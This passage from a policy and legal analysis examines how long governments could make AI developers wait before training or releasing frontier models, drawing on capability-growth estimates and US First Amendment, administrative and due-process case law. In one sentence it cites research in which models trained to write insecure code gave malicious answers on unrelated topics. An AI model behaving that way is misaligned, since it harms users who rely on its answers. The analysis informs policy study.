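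**Borrowing from other regulators** is quick and gives a number that officials and courts already know. Drug trials and mergers have 30-day waiting periods, and new chemicals have a 90-day one. Security researchers also commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which would have been an apt precedent for an order about hacking, but the draft order mentions none of these. A borrowed number is also justified only to the extent that the two cases are comparable. The FDA's 30 days apply to a supervised trial in a limited number of people, while a popular AI model can reach hundreds of millions.

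The 30-day period in the American AI Security Act may come more directly from the executive order itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Rep. Josh Gottheimer's case for the bill but gives no reason for the length. If he did take the number from the order, the bill would apply a length negotiated for a voluntary review to a mandatory one.

**Bargaining** requires only the parties' opening positions and some idea of what each will accept. It shows how much delay companies will tolerate, which is weak evidence of how much would be useful. But tolerance matters under a voluntary scheme, because a 90-day review that no developer joins gives officials no time. This defence of a bargained interval is much weaker for Gottheimer's bill, because companies can't opt out of a mandatory review.

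### When the floor is above the ceiling

The waiting period has to be long enough for testing and other people's preparation to finish. If both can start on the same day, the minimum is whichever takes longer. If software makers can't start preparing until testers have found something, part of the preparation time is added to the testing time. The maximum is the length of the country's lead, at least if it is acting alone and wants to stay ahead.

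The floor applies to each model, but the ceiling applies to all the waiting combined. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up. If that is the ceiling, and a training gate made developers finish 46 days of testing and repair on one model before training the next, seven gates would fit within the year at 322 days, but an eighth would bring the total to 368.

Longer studies would reach the ceiling after fewer waiting periods. The laboratory trial with novices took almost eight months from the first session to the published results. If a law required a trial like that before every new training run, only one would fit within a year. If the American lead is as short as the low estimates suggest, even one might not fit.

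No length solves this, so something else has to change. Running the slow trials continuously, or offering risky functions only to vetted customers, would reduce the minimum length. Better security against theft and copying, or an agreement with China, could increase the maximum. The upper end of Amodei's "year or two" is more than AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain alone.

The ceiling is much less strict for a release hold, which costs the country customers and revenue more than its technical lead.

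### What a wait costs in capability

A number of days means little without the rate of progress during them. In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of task a model can complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. If the trend is steady,

growth during the wait = 2^(length of wait ÷ doubling time)

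| Wait | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 30 days | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Nine months | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| One year | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |

These figures show roughly how much progress a training gate postpones, and how far a developer's internal models could move ahead of the one it is waiting to release under a release hold. Under the nine-month age rule, a developer would do its AI research with models that handle tasks perhaps a fifth to an eighth as long as those its newest model can handle.

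The last column uses METR's trend for the whole period since 2019, and the columns differ enough to cast doubt on all of them. A fit that starts in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting year. In March 2026 METR also corrected its modelling, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. At an 89-day doubling time, a 20% reduction equals about 29 days of progress, which is about the effect of a 30-day hold. The newest models have since passed METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, so these data can't show whether the trend has continued.

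Task length is also a narrow measure of danger. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can work twice as long on a program isn't necessarily twice as useful to someone making a biological virus. The table is good enough to show that nine months is a far bigger intervention than 30 days, but not whether 60 days is better than 45.

### If progress accelerates

According to one tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first part of 2026. The six months in the 2023 letter therefore covered about one release gap, while the 90 days in the draft order covered almost two. The companies used this pace to argue for a shorter review. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that the same pace is why the government needs reviews at all.

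If AI systems speed up AI research, the disagreement over the length of the wait will get sharper. Suppose the doubling time for task length fell from about 90 days to 45. A 90-day wait would then cover a fourfold increase instead of a twofold one, and a government that wanted to limit the delay to one doubling would have to cut the wait to 45 days. Faster AI tools could also shorten some of the testing.

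The AI Futures Project argues that delay is most valuable late in the process, which would instead favor a longer interval at that stage. Each new model would also differ more from the last, so testers would have more to examine. Cells would grow no faster, and hospital managers would find it no easier to schedule an update.

The case for lengthening the interval looks stronger on safety grounds, but the American lead over China may be too short to allow it. If only American research accelerated, the lead measured in days would grow, because China would need longer to catch up at its old pace. If Chinese research accelerated too, China would close the same gap in capability sooner. Legislators who fixed the number of days in advance would have to guess which of these would happen. AI Futures Project suggests that officials measure capabilities, including those of internal models, and adjust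 the limits as capabilities change.

### Days or completed tasks

A law can avoid guessing how long the work takes by ending the wait when the work is done. Suppose it requires a fixed set of tests, repairs for any serious fault and a warning to affected software makers. One developer finishes in 20 days and another needs 75. A 30-day hold would make the first wait ten days after finishing and let the second release its model with 45 days of work left. If the wait instead ends when the tasks are complete, each developer waits only as long as its own model requires and can shorten the wait by preparing well.

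If the waiting period ends when a list of tasks is complete, both sides can abuse the list. A developer can rush a test to tick it off, and a reviewer can prolong the wait by asking for one more result. Competitors and customers also can't plan around a date that nobody knows. A fixed number of days is much easier to enforce, since a court only has to check whether they have passed.

*Rolling Thresholds* combines the two, because its calendar stops if no model passes. For a release hold, a law could list tasks to finish and set both a short minimum wait, which gives outsiders time to act on warnings, and a maximum, after which the reviewer must decide. With a 14-day minimum and a 90-day maximum, the developers in the example could release after 20 and 75 days. Both limits would still need to be justified, but an error in either would affect fewer models than an error in a single fixed wait.

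## Prior restraint and other legal challenges in the United States

If a developer sued over a waiting period, judges would first ask whether training or releasing a model is speech, which the First Amendment protects. If it is, they would have to choose a legal test, and some are much stricter than others. They would also ask whether officials had the authority to impose the wait and had treated the developer fairly. Because no federal statute requires a wait yet, lawyers have to argue from older cases about encryption, films and parades.

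### Computer code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" his code, and later rules counted posting encryption code on the internet as an export. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for others to read, and that cryptographers express ideas in it as mathematicians do in equations. The government objected that code also operates a computer, but the majority did not think this removed its protection as speech. The dissenting judge considered encryption code mainly a tool, since most people who want it have no interest in reading it.

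The ruling lasted less than five months. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced a petition for a larger group of judges to rehear the case. That September, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) granted the rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing could take place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case returned to the trial court in 2000, and in 2003 the judge ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake in the dispute).

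The panel's opinion therefore binds no court, even in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Two other appeals court rulings still stand. *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that code can be speech. It still upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did and not the information it conveyed to people reading it.

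### Training, publishing weights and offering access

Training is harder to describe as speech than a developer's other activities, because it is a large computing job and a waiting period before it would leave the developer free to write about its methods. However, the Supreme Court said in a 2011 case about violent video games that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. If a model's output is speech, a developer could argue that training is part of creating it. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) goes further and describes a company's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails as editorial decisions.

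A government lawyer could compare a waiting period before training to a building permit. A newspaper needs a permit to build a printing plant, and the *Bernstein* majority repeated the Supreme Court's view that laws requiring building permits carry little danger of censorship. The comparison is strongest if the waiting period applies to every computing job above a certain size. A waiting period that applied only to language models would be closer to a permit that only newspapers needed.

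Publishing weights is more like publishing code, but nobody can read billions of numbers and find an idea in them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a developer's algorithms but not its weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs directly, and say the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*. The panel expressly gave no opinion on object code, because the case didn't involve any. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew its opinion after the government requested a rehearing, but Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

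Their comparison might still be right, but it has to be argued for without relying on *Bernstein*. The institute that supervised the work calls the paper a starting point in an area outside the institute's expertise. The abstract of a revised version, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, is more cautious and states that the First Amendment "may provide some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs.

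The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made a stronger case in a 2024 *Lawfare* article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argued that the code cases protect people who use code to communicate with others, whereas developers mostly distribute weights so that others can run the model. Some distribution could still be expressive, such as when a researcher publishes altered weights to demonstrate a finding. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Junger* offers some support for a broader right, since the judges noted that most people can't read a musical score either. But musicians can, while even specialists have to run experiments to learn what a set of weights does.

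Offering access to a hosted model has the best claim to First Amendment protection, because users receive words. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the amendment should generally cover those words even though an AI system has no rights of its own. They reason that its creators have a right to speak through it, and that its users have a right to read its output and use it in their own speech. The argument from readers' rights is the strongest. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign authors had no evident First Amendment rights.

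Barthold also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own content rules. However, the Court sent the two cases before it back to lower courts without a final decision, and it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decisions to an AI system. That question matters even more for a chatbot, because the developer doesn't see its answers before the user does.

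Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no human intends to say the particular things a model produces. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Mark and Scher take the middle position that the First Amendment will protect output when a person uses the model as a tool for expression, but will not protect the model as a speaker.

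The speech argument is weaker for models that act on their own. In 2000 the Second Circuit denied full First Amendment protection to trading software whose users followed its instructions to buy and sell mechanically, because the words served only to trigger a transaction. An AI agent that breaks into a computer is even further from communicating with anyone. But the same model may both write essays and attack networks, and a hold on its release delays both uses.

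### Orders against a single publication

The classic prior restraint is an official order forbidding a particular publication. In June 1971 the Nixon administration obtained a court order that stopped *The New York Times* from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later, six to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

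Lawyers usually quote a more specific test, that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. This wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which only one other justice joined, although Mark and Scher attribute it to the Court as a whole.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), one judge found that the government had met a test of this kind and barred a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

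A government that wanted to stop one dangerous AI model could cite *The Progressive*, particularly if testers had shown that the model gave novices a working method for making a biological weapon. The government would struggle if other models already did the same. Fable 5 would have been a hard case because, in Anthropic's tests, weaker models reproduced the results that had alarmed officials.

### Permission to speak

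Most waiting periods would apply to a whole class of models, so courts would probably compare them to licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema showed it. The Court allowed a board to review films in advance only with these safeguards:

1. The board must decide, or go to court to stop the film, within a brief period that the law specifies. Until a judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the status quo.
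2. A court must reach a final decision promptly.
3. The board has to bring the case and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.

In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices relaxed the last of these safeguards. They thought the city did not have to go to court itself, because its officials were not judging individual works and a business that needs a licence to open has every reason to sue. Three others wanted to keep all the safeguards, so the point remained unsettled. Six justices agreed that Dallas had broken the rule on time, because the police chief had 30 days to approve a licence but the inspections required first had no deadline. In 2004 the Court added that ordinary court procedures are usually fast enough for licences with reasonably objective criteria.

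A still looser rule applies to permits that don't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the city required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. The Court held unanimously that the city did not have to follow the *Freedman* procedures, because officials were managing the use of the parks rather than judging messages. The standards for granting permits still had to be clear enough for a court to review a refusal.

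These cases give a rough idea of how long a wait American courts will accept. The table adds three others: *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), a Supreme Court ruling on Chicago's film censorship; *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), on obscene material at the border; and *NAACP v. City of Richmond* (1984), a Ninth Circuit ruling on a march in California.

| Case | Activity | Waiting time | Result |
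|---|---|---|---|
| *Teitel* | Showing a film | 50–57 days before the city went to court | Too long |
| *Thirty-Seven Photographs* | Importing photographs | 14 days to start a court case, 60 more to decide it | Allowed |
| *Richmond* | Holding a parade | 20 days' notice | Too long |
| *FW/PBS* | Opening an adult business | 30 days, plus inspections with no deadline | Not allowed |
| *Bernstein* panel | Exporting encryption code | 90 days, or referral to the president with no deadline | Not allowed, opinion later withdrawn |
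| *Thomas* | Holding a large park event | Up to 28 days | Allowed |

No single waiting period is safe from legal challenge in every case. A march responding to an event may lose its point if it is delayed 20 days, while a language model will usually be as useful a month later. A developer's objection that it might lose its place as the leading company in that time concerns a commercial injury more than an injury to speech.

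### Rules aimed at what a model does

A court might instead decide that a waiting period regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. It would then apply a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a protester who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government must have the power to make the rule, and the rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit added, quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule will directly reduce them.

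If the rule depends on the content of speech, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. The tests in a pre-release review make it hard to say whether strict scrutiny applies. Checking whether a model can break into a network looks like a test of function, but checking whether it explains how to make a virus looks more like a test of content, because the danger is that someone will read and use the explanation.

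Even a test of function can affect what a model says. Mark and Scher cite research in which models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and training a model to pass a safety test might similarly change its ordinary answers. They recommend that legislators plan for both standards. They believe a carefully drafted rule could survive strict scrutiny, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

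Barthold is much more sceptical, and argues in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026) that most current proposals to regulate AI output would fail strict scrutiny. His examples are bans on companion chatbots for children and on AI systems that give expert advice. His conclusion doesn't easily extend to waiting periods, because these bans indefinitely restrict what a model may say to a user, whereas a waiting period delays a whole model whatever it says.

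The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok favours the government. The Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted Congress's concern that China might collect Americans' data through the app, even if it had not yet done so. A court that showed the same deference would probably accept that preventing cyberattacks is an important interest, but Congress would still need evidence that a waiting period would reduce them.

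### Three waiting periods in court

The American AI Security Act provides for a 30-day review with release by default. If a court treats the review as content-neutral, 30 days is close to the 28 days that the Supreme Court accepted in *Thomas*. If it applies *Freedman*, a 60-day review is slightly longer than the one the Court rejected in *Teitel*. Release by default helps the government under either approach because officials can't suppress a model by failing to decide.

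The bill is more vulnerable to legal challenge once the NSA has made its recommendations, which developers would generally have to follow. The agency would need published standards, and developers would need a quick way to challenge a recommendation. If the agency used classified benchmarks, as the executive order does, a developer might not know why its model had failed. A judge can examine classified evidence privately, but if the law contains no standard, the judge can't easily tell whether an official applied one consistently.

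An **open-ended licence** is the hardest of the three to defend in court if releasing a model is speech. The *Bernstein* panel objected that the export rules set no deadline once an application had gone to the president, so officials could make the 90-day limit meaningless. The same objection would apply to a review that ends only when the reviewer is satisfied, as in Third Way's proposal, or to a waiting period that the regulator can restart at will. Congress could fix much of the problem by adding a final deadline, written criteria and prompt access to a court. Without them, courts might uphold the licence only for training, and only if they agreed that training is not speech.

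Under a **fixed interval with no review**, every developer waits the same 90 days, so no official has discretion over who may speak. This largely avoids the problem in the licensing cases, but makes it harder to show that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary, because it would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, partly because the state hadn't shown that it had seriously tried less restrictive measures. A developer would argue that testing each model is one such measure. Congress would need evidence that the wait itself is useful, for example because software makers need 90 days to patch their products.

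| Rule | Main strength | Main weakness | Useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review, release by default | Silence can't block a model | Secret standards, limited court review | Publish criteria and guarantee a fast appeal |
| Open-ended licence | Judges each model separately | Delay without limit | Add a final deadline |
| Fixed interval, no review | No official discretion | Delays harmless models too | Document what others do with the time |

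*Freedman* favours short deadlines, but the laboratory studies discussed earlier take months, so the rule most likely to survive a constitutional challenge may not be the one that most improves safety. A law could reduce this conflict by allowing the government to hold a model beyond the first month only if it persuaded a judge that a specific test had found a specific danger.

### Who can impose a wait

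Even a waiting period that satisfies the First Amendment needs legal authority. Executive Order 14409 cites the Constitution and federal law in general but names no statute that allows the president to hold back a model. It doesn't need one because participation is voluntary. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so if officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, a developer could complain or leave the programme but could not sue under the order.

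A mandatory wait would almost certainly require an act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models would qualify, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. An agency also can't count on courts to defer to its reading of a vague law, because the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

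Presidents have nonetheless looked for authority in existing laws. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on large training runs under the Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher think the act could support reporting requirements but not a restriction on release, since its purpose is to increase the supply of essential goods. The Commerce Department's testing centre couldn't impose a waiting period either, because its parent institute sets voluntary standards and is not a regulator.

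Congress could set the length of the waiting period itself or leave it to an agency. An agency would have to explain the number it chose, and courts can strike down a rule whose explanation is arbitrary. The agency would find it difficult to justify a number, since almost none of the current proposals give a reason for the waiting period they recommend. Congress doesn't have to explain its numbers in the same way, although a court applying the First Amendment might still ask what the wait achieves.

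An agency must also normally publish a draft rule and consider public comments, which can take so long that several generations of models come out in the meantime. Mark and Scher point out that rules involving military or foreign affairs, and some emergency rules, can skip this step. They suggest that Congress also speed up the process by adding exemptions from White House review. Each exemption would let the agency update its criteria faster, but would also give developers less warning and judges a less complete record to review.

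### Export controls as a substitute

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to withdraw two models from the market. The 2018 export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually sue agencies. A developer would have to argue that officials had exceeded their authority under the export-control law or violated the Constitution.

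Anthropic could argue that Congress authorised controls on exports but not on domestic sales, and that an order which in practice shuts down a model for everyone controls both. The government could reply that it had restricted only foreign nationals and that Anthropic chose how to comply. Courts have not settled how far the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

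The *Bernstein* panel considered an earlier version of the same export regulations. It rejected the argument that limiting the rule to exports avoided the First Amendment, because Bernstein had a right to speak to a foreign audience and posting code online also reached Americans. The June order had no time limit, while the rule the panel rejected set an initial 90-day limit. Since millions of people were already using Fable 5, the order also changed the status quo that *Freedman* allows officials to preserve. If access to a model is protected speech, such an order would be harder to defend than a hold before release.

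### Notice, hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts the states and would apply to a waiting period imposed by California or New York. Under either amendment, a developer must first show that it has a legal interest to protect. A company applying for a licence has little claim if officials are free to grant or refuse it, but a stronger one if the law promises a licence to anyone who meets set conditions. A company that already holds a licence has the strongest claim. Mark therefore recommends that the law define when a developer acquires an interest in its model.

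How much process the developer then gets depends on what it stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake, and how urgent the government's reason is. In an emergency, officials can often act first and hold a hearing soon after, which is how the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would work. Giving Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply, as happened in June, might be acceptable if the danger were imminent, but a claim of imminent danger would be hard to reconcile with the government having tested the model before its release.

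In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near a naval site for national security reasons. The court held that the company was still entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before losing its property. A developer whose model failed the NSA's review could ask for the same rights, though the most important test results might be classified.

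A developer could also claim compensation for a model it can't sell, but this is a weak argument against a temporary wait. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of the owners' property. But it suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of bans longer than a year, so the open-ended pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be more vulnerable to such a claim than a 90-day wait.

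### Pressure without a formal rule

The government can also delay a model by making companies fear the consequences of refusing a voluntary review. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), and the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), both make this criticism of the 2026 arrangement. Earlier, when the White House told Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, thezvi used the term "prior restraint" in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, though he thought such a regime could be right if the government ran it well.

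American courts sometimes treat informal pressure as censorship. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers lists of objectionable books and mentioned possible prosecution. In 2024 it unanimously held that a New York regulator could not threaten insurers to make them stop doing business with a gun-rights group. A developer could rely on these cases if it had evidence of a threat and a court accepted that its model was speech. Coercion would be harder to prove if the developer had publicly agreed to the delay, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

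Officials with this much discretion can also use it against a company for other reasons. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, arguing that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company. That dispute was not about a waiting period, but it led some people to suspect that the June export order was also meant as punishment. According to Reason, David Sacks denied this and said the order was only about keeping people from a "cyber weapon".

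### Cases that end before a ruling

Other lawsuits in 2026 bear on waiting periods indirectly. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe California as an early test of whether a state can make AI companies disclose information about their models. Many proposed waiting periods come with reporting duties, so a ruling against the state could deny reviewers some of the information they would need, even if the wait itself survived.

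The customer that sued over the June export order challenged an actual delay, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to remedy. *Bernstein* and *The Progressive* also ended without a final ruling on the main question. Courts make an exception to dismissal for restrictions that are likely to recur but too short to litigate, and a 30-day hold on every new model would fit this exception well. A developer that released models every two months could show that it would soon face the same wait again, but it would have to be willing to sue the agency about to review its next model.
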